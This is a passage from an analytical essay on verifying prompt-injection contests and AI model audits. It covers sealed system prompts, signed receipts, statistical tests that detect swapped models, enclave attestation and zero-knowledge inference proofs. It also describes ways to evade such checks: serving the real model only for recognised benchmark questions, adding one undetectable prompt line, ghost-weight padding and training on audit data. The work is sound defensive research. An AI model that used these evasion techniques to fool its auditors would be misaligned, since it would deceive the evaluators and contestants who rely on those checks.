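The record of the rules is weaker. Debenedetti and colleagues say that they changed the rules several times and that the published version is "the best approximation" of the final ones. For example, the published version gives 96 hours for a special bonus period that lasted 36 hours for the OpenAI model. These look like ordinary difficulties of running a new event, but a team that felt cheated would have had no exact text to appeal to.

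Later contests have mostly tested AI agents that use tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long challenge in spring 2025 with 44 scenarios and $171,800 in prizes. Players did not know which models they were attacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports on a contest against ten models and five defences, and supports the SaTML finding that attacks tailored to a defence tend to get past it. In that contest, a program checked whether the agent had carried out both the user's task and the attacker's, so the result did not depend on a human judge.

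GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are old models, and some recent systems are much harder to break. The Defiant counted 64,526 prompts and only five successful players in a later game like Freysa. A secret that no player extracts is therefore less suspicious today than it would have been in 2024.

### Four disclosure policies

A host can choose among four policies for the system prompt, which differ in how much they harm the game and in what players can check.

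| Policy | Cost to the game | What players can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public throughout | Players can rehearse on their own copies, and working out the defence is no longer part of the challenge | During play, whether the published prompt makes a win possible |
| Revealed in stages | Late players know more than early ones | Early players can check only afterwards, and need a commitment from the first day |
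| Sealed and opened at the end | The host must record every change and cannot reuse the prompt as a secret | After play, whether the host fixed the prompt in advance and whether it allowed a win |
| Never revealed | None during play, but the result convinces only people who trust the host | Only their own chats |

HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition with $37,500 in prizes, used the first policy. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes how players saw the prompt template for each challenge and their own text inserted into it. A host that needs a hidden flag can come close to this by redacting part of the prompt. Executive Offense describes a training game, HackTheAgent, that gives players the system prompt and redacts some of it in the later levels. Redaction is probably the best choice for most contests, because players can see what the flag is for and how the host protects it. But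 a redaction can hide more than a flag, so the host should also commit to the complete text.

Sealing the system prompt makes more sense when working out the defence is part of the test. A company testing a real product's confidential prompt may be unwilling to reveal it even after the competition, and could instead ask an outside party to check it privately.

The fourth policy is hardest to defend when the person who wrote the prompt profits when attackers fail. HackQuest describes InjectMe, a 2026 project in which a defender puts up a prize pool protected by a hidden prompt and attackers pay for each attempt. If nobody succeeds, the defender keeps everything. The project runs its judging on protected hardware, which may show that the judge followed its rules but does not show that the prompt can be beaten.

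### A sealed prompt, step by step

Take the company that offers $10,000 to anyone who can make its chatbot reveal a secret phrase, and suppose that it wants to keep the prompt hidden for the month of play. A commitment to the prompt alone would be too narrow, since the company could make the game harder without touching a word of it. It should write one file, a manifest, that covers everything able to affect a reply or a result:

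- The full system prompt, with the flag in its place.
- The exact version of the model. SaTML's rules named gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, which is much more precise than "GPT-3.5".
- The sampling settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of a reply.
- Every filter, in the order in which it runs, along with the prompt of any second model. Alea Research describes a second model in Freysa that screened messages for manipulation, and somebody who read only the main prompt would not have known about it.
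- The tools the model can use, including their descriptions and the code that carries out its requests.
- The rule for what the model sees of earlier messages. In Freysa this included at least ten messages from previous players, according to Starlog, so the same attack could meet a different context each time.
- The exact condition for winning and, if a language model is the judge, that model's version and prompt.

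Before play, the company publishes two salted hashes, one of the manifest and one of the flag. Because the flag has its own hash, the company can confirm a win without revealing the manifest.

During play, each player gets a receipt with every reply. The receipt contains the player's message, the reply, the time, the version number of the manifest in force, and a salted hash of the unfiltered reply. The company signs the receipt digitally so that it cannot disown the exchange later. Freysa's developers have published similar software, 0xfreysa's *nitriding-agent*, which signs the model's name, the system prompt, the messages, the tools and the reply together. The signed record leaves out the temperature, which a manifest would supply. A dishonest company could still put "version 1" on a reply that came from some other system. Ruling this out would require attestation, a signed hardware report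 of the software that is running.

Now suppose that on the ninth day the company discovers a fault. One of its filters blocks every message in Korean, including harmless ones. It should handle the repair in the open:

1. The company pauses the game.
2. It writes version 2 of the manifest and commits to it.
3. It adds an entry to a public log, giving the time, the new commitment, the part that changed, the reason, and a hash of the previous entry.
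4. It restarts the game, and receipts now carry the number 2.
5. It judges all earlier messages under version 1.

Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so the company cannot quietly delete or rewrite an old entry if players have kept a copy of the latest one. Anthropic has already pledged to publish the default system prompts of its Claude products with notes on each change, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. A host can also give up the power to make changes alone. In a later version of Freysa, described in onchainlu's *Freysa*, several committee members had to approve each update, and the new code was public.

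A log can prove that the host announced a change, but not that the change was fair. In Freysa's Act IV, a contest with a prize of more than $200,000, the host rewarded players for voting with the majority and then switched to rewarding the minority, according to Bankless. The host announced the switch, but anyone who had planned around the old rule lost out. The rules of a sealed game should state in advance which changes the host may make. It is reasonable to let the host repair a broken filter, but not strengthen the defence against an attack that is close to winning.

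### Checking transcripts after the opening

When the game ends, the company releases every version of the manifest, the salts and the unfiltered replies. A player who saved their receipts can then do the following:

1. Hash each manifest with its salt and compare the result with the log.
2. Compare the versions to see whether each change matches the reason the company gave. If version 2 also blocks a trick that somebody tried the night before, this is where it shows.
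3. Confirm that the flag is in the prompt, and search the saved chats for it. A player may find that they had extracted the flag and that the company wrongly rejected it.
4. Hash the unfiltered replies to check them against the receipts, then run the filters on them. A simple filter program gives the same output every time, so any difference means that the company ran something else.
5. Send the saved messages to a fresh copy of the whole system and compare the replies.

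The first four checks give definite answers, except where a filter is itself a language model. The fifth, a replay, usually does not, because a language model normally picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it calculates.

Suppose a replay shows that a certain message extracts the flag from the committed system 30% of the time. If a player sent it once during the contest and got a refusal, that doesn't show that the organizer ran a different system, since the committed one would refuse 70% of the time. But 20 refusals in 20 separate chats would be strong evidence, because the probability of that with the committed system is 0.7^20, or about 1 in 1,250. Few players repeat a message that often, particularly if they pay for each attempt, but a group of players could pool their receipts.

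Replays are less useful for checking a suspicious win. Suppose a friend of the host wins with a weak-looking message, and critics replay it 1,000 times without success. If the message had a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, 1,000 failures in a row would happen about 90% of the time, so the critics would have shown very little. Card points out that if the model's output in Freysa was random, any message had some chance, however small, of triggering the payment.

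A host can reduce the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely piece of text each time. Replies from a large commercial service can still vary, because its servers process many requests together and tiny rounding differences sometimes change which piece is most likely. A single changed word can then alter the rest of the reply. Companies also retire old models. Anybody can still download Llama 2 and replay the SaTML chats that used it, but replaying the others requires OpenAI to keep the same version of GPT-3.5 available.

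A host can prepare for disputes by choosing a model with downloadable weights and recording in the manifest the software version, the type of hardware and the seed (the number a computer starts from when generating random choices). A replay with the same seed and setup should reproduce the original replies almost exactly, so a player whose receipts differ substantially from the replay would have real evidence against the host.

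## Checking that the committed system is the one that answers

Sealing the prompt does not prove that the committed system is the one that answers. A company can commit to a manifest that names one model and one prompt, run something else on its server, and sign every receipt as usual. The hashes will still match when the company opens the manifest, because the file has not changed.

Companies that sell access to language models have the same opportunity, and most research on the problem concerns them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money without customers noticing, such as serving a smaller model, cutting its reasoning short, using a cheaper system prompt or reusing an old answer to a similar question. A dishonest host could use the same methods to change a contest's result. Signed replies don't rule this out. *AEX* (2026), a signing scheme for model services,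 explicitly does not prove which exact weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were used or that there was no hidden prompt.

Contestants can look for oddities in the replies, the host can run the system on hardware that reports which software it is running, or the host can prove mathematically that the calculation was done correctly. Each method generally gives stronger evidence than the one before it but takes more resources.

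### Comparing the replies with a known model

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) checks whether a service is running the expected model by comparing its replies with those of a trusted copy. The tester sends the same prompts to both and measures how much the two sets of replies differ, for instance by counting the positions at which the characters don't match. The tester then shuffles replies between the sets many times, measuring the difference each time. If the original sets differ more than nearly all the shuffled ones, the service is probably running something else.

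Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each of 100 prompts once to the service and 100 times to their own copy of the model. They score each reply by how highly their copy ranked its words, then find where the service's score falls among the 100 scores from their copy. If the models are the same, the service's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among them. The test flags the service if its scores cluster in one part of the range, using a threshold that wrongly flags an honest service about 5% of the time.

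To measure the test's power, its chance of catching a cheat, Zhu and colleagues sent a varying share of requests to a different system, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was 86% to 90% for hidden jailbreak prompts, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules. It was 39% to 64% when the substitute was the same model with its weights rounded to 4 bits to save money. With 8 bits, the average was 5% to 13%, little better than the false-alarm rate.

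Honest services can also differ from the tester's copy. Zhu and colleagues found that one provider's replies lacked a leading space, which alone made the older two-pile test flag the provider every time. When they restored the space, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by testing against many honest set-ups at once. They calculate a score for each reply:

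z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Surprise measures how improbable the words were under the claimed model. Mei and colleagues pick the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch average about zero, which compensates for differences that affect every reply. They then count the replies that score above 3. They set the threshold for this count by running their own copy in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and it was between 5 and 8 replies in 200.

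On 26 honest services, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers also simulated services that answered one request in ten with another model, using six substitutes and both short and long replies. With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of catching the substitution in 13 of 16 combinations. An audit required less than 16 cents in fees and a few minutes on a graphics processor. After the researchers calibrated the two older tests to the same honest configurations, those tests caught none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on. But on long replies, the new test missed one substitute at least 93% of the time, even when that substitute answered a quarter of 400 requests. It was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform.

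### Why a small prompt change can escape

The services Mei and colleagues tested include one that openly adds its own system prompt to every chat. The test flagged this service in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, so a prompt that affects everything a model writes is easy to detect.

A dishonest contest host would more likely add a single line, such as an order never to write the instructions backwards. Suppose this line alters one in a thousand replies to ordinary questions. A batch of 200 questions then has an 18% chance of producing at least one altered reply, and the test by Mei and colleagues needs at least six odd replies to flag a change. A larger sample doesn't help much, because the share of odd replies stays well below what the test allows for in honest services. *AgentProv* (2026) compares an AI agent's choice of tools rather than its wording, so it would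 miss any line that never affects that choice.

A host can also treat tests and attacks differently. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognise benchmark questions and answer only those with the real model. This is particularly easy in a prompt-injection game, because attacks don't look like ordinary questions. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the shuffling test and the ranking test both check whether replies fit the model's overall distribution. These tests can show that a service usually runs the claimed model, but not that the model produced the single reply that may decide a contest.

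During play, contestants also can't run a reference copy of a system whose prompt they haven't seen, but they can still look for changes over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for inputs for which a model gives two next words almost equal probability. A slight change to the model can change which word it picks, so repeating these inputs every day is a sensitive test for changes, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods. *You've Changed* (2025) compares larger samples of text from different dates and reports that this can reveal subtle prompt injections too. It also proposes that developers pool such samples in shared observatories, which would suit contestants well. But both methods only detect changes, so they would miss a host that had cheated from the first day.

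After the host reveals the prompt, contestants can test directly whether the system used it. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes Prompt Detective, a method that collects several replies to each question in a set under two system prompts. It turns the replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, averages them for each prompt and measures how close the two averages are. It then shuffles the replies between the two prompts to test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Contestants could use replies they saved during the game as one of the two sets.

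### Hardware that reports what it is running

An enclave is a part of a computer that the chip isolates from the rest, so that even the operator should be unable to read or alter its contents. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outsider can find out what software an enclave is running.

As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the application. The chip puts these hashes, called measurements, in a report and signs it with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the silicon. The signed report is called an attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips' keys, so anyone can check that a real chip signed the attestation.

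A measurement means little to someone who doesn't know which software produces it. The developers therefore need to publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Contestants don't all have to rebuild the code, because if the host has substituted other software, one honest person who rebuilds it and publishes the mismatch is enough to expose the substitution.

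Contestants also have to check that the report is fresh, because a host could otherwise show an old one from before it changed the system. Each contestant sends a nonce, a random number used once, and checks that the signed report contains it. The report should also contain a public key that the enclave created when it started, and the contestant uses that key to secure the connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that this ties the report to the live session. Otherwise, a host could run the committed system in one enclave to produce reports and answer contestants from another machine.

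Attestation is much less useful when the code is secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with proprietary code can prove that something ran correctly, but a verifier who doesn't know the code learns nothing about whether to trust it. A contest host can avoid this problem by publishing the program and keeping only the prompt secret. The program loads the prompt as data and includes the prompt's hash in what the enclave signs.

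Contestants still have to trust several parties:

- The chip maker, such as Intel or AMD, signs the certificates and writes firmware that nobody outside can rebuild. When the model runs on a graphics processor, they have to trust that processor's maker as well.
- The cloud operator has physical possession of the machine. Trask and colleagues argue that it would have to collude with the chip maker to cheat.
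- The writers of the software can undo the protection by mistake. If they leave remote login switched on, an administrator can change the program after the chip has signed the report.

Hardware attacks published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that a dishonest operator may not need the chip maker's help. In several, a person with physical access to a server attached inexpensive equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory, and some of the attacks recovered keys used to sign attestations. Anyone who holds such a key can sign a report about software that never ran. So a host should run the enclave on a server rented from a cloud company with no stake in the result, not on one in its own building. Contestants should check that the report comes from that company's hardware and that the firmware is up to date.

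### The Double Blind Evals pilot

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a pilot that used an enclave to keep Google DeepMind's model weights secret from the evaluators and the evaluators' test prompts secret from Google DeepMind. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from AILuminate, a test of harmful behaviour published by the industry group MLCommons, and the evaluators were concerned that revealing them could let them leak into training data. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, handled the prompts.

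The procedure uses PySyft, software from an organization called OpenMined, and has seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One party rents the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed report and checks it.
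4. If necessary, each uploads a mock version of its material, so that the other can write code that fits.
5. Each uploads its real material over an encrypted connection. A party may black out parts of its code, provided that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Each reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on.

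The pilot ran on a Google cloud machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, both in their confidential modes. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test on the same model with private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

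Trask and colleagues published no scores from either test, but they report that the procedure worked with a proprietary model and a closed benchmark. They believe this was the first time. An earlier trial in 2024, with the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic, had used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of data. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it in the pilot. They think legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing.

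The stated limits are important. Gemini's code relies on proprietary components, and rewriting it with open ones would have been too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all the code or confine it to the approved list. Outsiders can't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system builds because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services both sign and verify the attestation report.

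Google owned the model, operated the cloud and vouched for the enclave, and half of the paper's 30 authors list it as an affiliation. AVERI was hiding its prompts from Google, so it could not rely on the usual argument for enclaves, that the cloud operator has no reason to conspire against its customer. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but the pilot required more trust in Google than the term "double-blind" implies. A contest with the same arrangement should at least use a different company's cloud. Readers of a published score would also want to know whether the weights in the enclave were the ones used in Google's public service, and the paper describes no check of this.

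### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives three requirements for such a proof: an honest prover can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement, no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false one, and the exchange reveals only that the statement is true.

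To use this with a hidden model, the host publishes a commitment to the weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. The proof shows that the host has weights that match the commitment and produce this reply to this message. The commitment can also cover a hidden system prompt. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, so nobody has to trust a chip maker or cloud operator.

Proving used to be extremely slow. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) ran zkLLM, a system from 2024, on a consumer graphics card. It took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter per token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes). By this measure, zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second, and *Sable*'s own system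 takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths on a model with 32 billion parameters. Better hardware explains part of the gain, and *Sable*'s system does not yet hide the model's weights. Another recent system, FlashProve, hides them and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second, counting only the parameters that the model uses for each token. At that rate, proving a 1,000-token exchange with a model that uses 30 billion parameters per token takes about 17 seconds.

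Even at this speed, proving a reply takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast server needs to read the same text, according to Song. Song considers it a more fundamental problem that these systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while commercial services use rounded decimals. On long texts the two versions can give different replies, which leaves an honest provider unable to prove the reply it gave. This matters less for a contest, because the host can serve the whole-number version from the start.

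A valid proof also doesn't show how good or how large the model is. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider can place a small model inside the declared structure of a big one and fill the remaining space with "ghost weights", which pass their input through unchanged or carry no signal. The provider then answers at the cost of running the small model, and every proof verifies because the padded model gives the same replies. The attack requires secret weights, so if the manifest names a model that anyone can download, contestants can check for it by comparing the commitment with the public file.

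### Cheaper proofs by spot checks

In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues proposed checking only a small random part of the calculation. A neural network consists of layers of nodes, and each node calculates its value from the values of nodes in the previous layer. The server records all of these values while answering and, with its reply, publishes the root of a Merkle tree built from them. The verifier then picks a random path from the output back to the input. For every node on the path, the server reveals its value, the values that fed into it and the weights, and the verifier repeats the calculation.

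Committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds on the Llama 2 model, compared with 388 seconds to produce a zkLLM proof. Verification took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds, but the proof grew from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes.

The method relies on the observation, not a theorem, that two neural networks with substantially different outputs should also differ in many of their internal values, so most paths should expose a swap. This held in experiments with the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which have very similar weights. The researchers also tried to forge internal values for the chat model by adjusting them gradually, but none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing.

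A cheat who changes as little as possible is much harder to catch. If the server falsifies one node in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting it, and the verifier would need to check about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. The method is also not zero-knowledge, because it reveals weights and internal values. Since each path runs back to the input, it could also expose parts of a hidden prompt.

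Song's system, published in November 2026, combines spot checks with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider commits to the weights, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing words, then serves the model normally and proves a random selection of steps afterwards. Every proof covers the whole committed prompt, so a proof would fail if the provider had used a different prompt, whichever steps were sampled. Proving one response from a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. The argument that this faster version of the software reveals nothing secret is still incomplete.

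Under the default settings, a response passes even if just under half of its tokens break the committed rule, which would be a serious weakness in a contest. Song chose this limit to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and says the system may miss small changes to the text. A flag is only a few tokens long, so a host could let the real model write a reply that reveals it, replace the flag with asterisks, and still produce a valid proof. Lowering the limit to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work, and replacing a short flag in a long reply would still fall under the limit.

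### Passing the audit with a bad model

Proofs can also cover claims about a model's quality, such as its accuracy on a test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) showed that such a proof can be mathematically sound but worthless in practice if the provider sees the test data before committing to the model.

Their example is an insurer that must prove the accuracy of a model for deciding claims but wants to deny as many claims as possible. The insurer takes the audit cases with their correct answers and adds slightly altered copies of each, all marked "deny". It then uses this data to train a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree gets every audit case right and denies almost everything else. No step of the proof fails, because the insurer trained the model correctly, committed to it and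 proved its real score. The manipulation is in the training data, which the auditor never sees.

Luck and colleagues ran versions of this attack on six public datasets, with 1,000 audit cases in most of them. In the most striking case, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. On three of the datasets, they trained models that looked almost perfectly fair to men and women in the audit but were almost completely unfair outside it. Standard statistical tests on the training data did not reliably detect the attack, since the attacker can add extra copies of the audit cases until the averages match.

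The researchers examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be if the auditor used a public dataset, which their descriptions allow. The main experiments used decision trees, and the evidence for neural networks is preliminary. But language models can memorise test questions, so the basic danger applies to them too.

The proposed fix is for the provider to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh test cases at random. The provider then proves its score on those cases. The sample also has to be large enough. If the auditor allows a margin δ on n cases, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). Suppose the limit is 5% errors and the auditor uses 10,000 cases with a margin of 2 percentage points. A model passes if it gets up to 7% of the cases wrong, and a model with a true error rate above 9% would fail with at least 99.9%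 probability. Halving the margin at the same confidence requires four times as many cases. The auditor can't reuse the cases once the provider has learned them.

### Applying the methods to a sealed-prompt contest

For the company that offers $10,000 for its chatbot's secret phrase and keeps the prompt sealed for a month, statistical tests are the only method contestants can use without its help. They could agree on a few dozen inputs that the chatbot is about equally likely to answer in different ways, repeat them every day, and compare any change the tests detect with the company's public log of changes. Once the prompt is published, they could test whether it produces replies like the ones they saved. These tests would probably expose a different model or a rewritten prompt but miss a single line added to block one trick. The contestants' pooled attack messages are a better sample for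 detecting such a line.

Such tests are practical only if messages are cheap. At Freysa's final price of about $420 per message, an audit of 200 requests would have cost $84,000. A free channel for testing wouldn't solve this, because a dishonest host could run the committed system there and a different one in the paid game.

An enclave would do much more. The company publishes the server program and rents the enclave from a cloud provider with no stake in the outcome. When the program starts, it checks the sealed manifest against the published commitment, confirms that the committed flag is in the prompt, and stops if either check fails. Contestants verify the attestation with a nonce, and the enclave signs their receipts with its own key. The company can't add a line to the prompt without a new entry in the log. Contestants also learn during play that the flag is in the chatbot's prompt,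 which Irarrázaval's contestants had to take on trust.

The attestation covers the model only if the model runs inside the enclave and the program checks the hash of the model's weights. If the program forwards messages to a commercial service such as OpenAI's, the attestation covers the prompt it sends and the reply it receives, but contestants must trust the service to run the model it names. That may be acceptable when the service has no stake in the contest, but not when it is a sponsor. The company can still give the flag to a friend, since it wrote the manifest.

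Full proofs are more feasible for a contest than for a busy commercial service. If the FlashProve rate held, proving 6,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, with 30 billion parameters in use, would take about 28 hours on one machine. Someone would still have to adapt the software to a hidden prompt and a set of filters. The company could save work by committing to the calculation behind each reply during play and proving only the disputed replies. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which the verifier can later ask for proof of any further part of a committed run, or all of it. If the company uses a downloadable model and opens everything at the end, contestants can rerun the disputed chats themselves, so proofs are mainly worth the effort when the prompt or the weights must stay secret permanently.

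The certification gap matters if the contest also tests the chatbot on ordinary questions, as SaTML's did. If the company knows those questions in advance, it can build a chatbot that answers them helpfully and refuses everything else. The company should therefore commit to the manifest first, and somebody else should then choose the questions.

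## Random draws that the host cannot steer

If someone other than the host picks the questions, contestants have to trust that person instead. A random draw avoids this if nobody can steer it. In the US lottery game Hot Lotto, the man responsible for the draw's security rigged it.

### The Hot Lotto fraud

Eddie Tipton was security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which helped several states run their lotteries, and had written the software that picked the numbers. On 23 December 2010 he bought a ticket in a shop in Des Moines, Iowa, that won $16.5 million six days later. As an employee he could not collect the prize, so other people tried to collect it for him. According to the Iowa Supreme Court's ruling, in FindLaw's *State of Iowa v. Eddie Tipton*, a Canadian man contacted the lottery in November 2011, but his description of the purchase did not match the shop's video.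 A Belize trust then presented the ticket about an hour before the one-year deadline, without naming the buyer, and the lottery refused to pay. Investigators released the video in October 2014, and an employee of Maine's lottery recognised Tipton, mainly by his voice.

A clumsy attempt to claim the prize exposed the fraud; nobody had noticed anything wrong with the draw. The association had since retired and wiped the two computers that generated the numbers, so prosecutors had to argue that Tipton had the opportunity to tamper with them. A month before the draw, he had entered the draw room to change the computers' clocks, while a faulty security camera recorded only about one second in every minute. A jury convicted him, and the court sentenced him to up to ten years in prison.

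Much better evidence came from Wisconsin, which had bought three number generators from the association and kept them. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), a consultant found an altered file in the machines' software. The file replaced the random numbers with predictable ones in draws held after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year. It calculated these numbers from facts such as the machine's name and the game's range of numbers, so anybody who knew the method could work out the winning numbers in advance.

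The consultant recreated the conditions of four past draws on the original machines and got the same winning numbers. Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes had won one of those draws, in December 2007, with numbers Tipton gave him on index cards, and collected $783,257.72 after tax. The Hot Lotto draw of 29 December 2010 was also held on a Wednesday, the 363rd day of the year.

The lotteries had taken precautions. An outside firm had checked the software, but it had not seen the altered file. Rhodes, a defendant hoping for leniency, told investigators that Tipton had told him how he got the file in. By this account, Tipton compiled the code in front of a camera while an auditor watched online, and slipped in a file with the same size and checksum (a short number used to detect changes in a file) as the real one. Before each Hot Lotto draw, officials also flipped a coin to choose between two machines.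 This gives little protection against somebody who can predict both machines and play both sets of numbers, and the buyer of the winning ticket had bought two tickets. Testing past results would probably have found nothing, because the altered file affected at most three draws a year.

In June 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It found that the time limit on the tampering charge had expired because investigators had delayed without good reason, and it left only the charge of fraudulently redeeming the ticket for a new trial. Hanson (2017), in *Court says verdict in Iowa lottery rigging case was flawed*, expected the ruling to have little practical effect because Tipton had already signed a plea agreement. Tipton then admitted in court that he had tampered with the generators so that accomplices could claim jackpots in Colorado, Oklahoma, Wisconsin and Kansas, as The Gazette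 reported. He was sentenced to up to 25 years in Iowa and also pleaded guilty to theft by fraud and computer crime in Wisconsin, according to WMAR's *Ex lottery worker who rigged winnings gets 25 years in prison*. He left prison in July 2022, according to Business Record's *Man behind largest lottery scam in U.S. history paroled from Iowa prison* (2022). He has claimed in a lawsuit that he pleaded guilty under duress, but the recreated draws are strong evidence of rigging even without the plea.

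The hosts of AI competitions make many random draws on their own machines, for instance to choose which questions to use, which judge sees which entry, or which part of a secret test to show to critics. An engineer with access to the machine could rig any of these draws with a line or two of code, and usually no regulator would have checked the software.

### Randomness from a public beacon

The host and a contestant could generate a random number together. Each secretly picks a number and commits to it, then both open their commitments and add the numbers. But whoever opens last can work out the total before opening, and can refuse to open if the total is unfavourable.

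A randomness beacon solves this by spreading the work over many operators, so that no single one can block the result. One such beacon, drand, is backed by 15 independent organizations, according to its *Join us as a partner!*. During set-up, the operators create a joint signing key. Each operator holds one share, and nobody ever holds the whole key. In each round, every operator signs the round's number with its share. Once enough operators have signed, anybody can combine their partial signatures into a full signature, whose hash is the random value. The main network issues a new value every three seconds.

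The number of operators needed to produce a signature is called the threshold. drand's *Cryptography* sets it at t = f + 1, where f is the largest number of operators assumed to be dishonest. If the threshold is eight out of 15, seven conspiring operators learn nothing about the value before the others sign. They cannot choose it either, because each round has only one valid signature, whichever eight operators produce it. Anyone can check that signature against the network's public key.

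According to drand's *Security Model*, eight colluding operators could calculate every future value. They could not change a value, but a host who learned one from them in advance could arrange its questions to suit the draw. If eight operators went offline, no new values would appear, which would delay a contest but not bias it.

Other public sources of randomness are less suitable. The Ethereum blockchain also produces random values, but the participants who propose the last blocks in each period can influence those values.

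To draw 500 questions from a pool of 5,000, a host can publish a commitment to the numbered list and name a future beacon round. When that round's value appears, a public program combines it with the hash of the list and uses the result to shuffle the question numbers. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same 500. The host has to name the round before its value exists, because otherwise it could search thousands of old rounds for one that picks the questions it wants.

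### The NoCherry protocol

The host of a private benchmark may want to prove that its questions are sound without publishing them all. It can show critics a sample, but if it chooses the sample it can leave out the bad questions. Wohnig and colleagues suggested that those who run a benchmark should publish hashes of all the tests first and reveal a random subset later. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, turned this idea into a detailed protocol called NoCherry. It works as follows:

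1. The host hashes each item with its own secret salt and lists the hashes.
2. It adds the share of items it will reveal and the number of the current beacon round, called the anchor round, a. It then signs the whole file.
3. It sends the file to several servers with independent operators. Each server records when the file arrived, and accepts it only if round a+2 is still more than a second away.
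4. When the beacon issues round a+2, each server combines the value with the hash of the file to work out which items the host must reveal.
5. Each server returns a signed receipt with the file, the arrival time, the beacon value and the list of selected items.
6. The host publishes the selected items and their salts.
7. Anybody can check the signatures, the beacon value and the timing, repeat the selection, and hash each item to see that it matches. If the host fails to reveal a selected item, the audit fails.

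The last step needs no connection to the servers, so the evidence remains valid after they shut down. The servers never have access to the contents of the items that stay secret. On a laptop, committing to 100,000 items takes 0.2 seconds, and checking a receipt takes about as long or less.

The anchor is needed because a file can reach one server just before a new beacon value and another just after it. If each server simply used the next value, they would select different samples, and the host could show whichever looked better. In an experiment with three servers, this split happened in half of the trials when the arrivals were spread over 1.5 seconds. With the anchor, all 807 accepted submissions used round a+2. However, servers must reject late files. When the host's software set the anchor using its own clock, 14 of 140 files failed to reach all three servers in time, all in trials with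 artificial delays of 2.5 seconds or more. The servers ran on a local test system, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen over the internet.

A dishonest server could still accept a file after the draw and backdate the receipt. The auditor therefore names several servers in advance and requires a receipt from each, so a late file passes only if every server backdates its receipt. Karamuk and colleagues support these claims with sketches of arguments instead of full proofs. Nobody had yet used the current version outside testing.

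### What a sample is likely to catch

Suppose that k of the n items are bad, and the beacon selects m. There are C(n, m) ways to choose m items from n, and C(n−k, m) of them avoid every bad item. The chance of selecting at least one bad item is therefore

1 − C(n−k, m)/C(n, m)

NoCherry can also decide on each item separately, selecting it with probability p. This suits a host that adds items one at a time. All k bad items then escape with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance of selecting at least one is

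1 − (1−p)^k

The first formula gives these chances for a 10% sample:

| Items in the set | Items selected | 1 bad | 5 bad | 10 bad | 50 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 42% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.6% |
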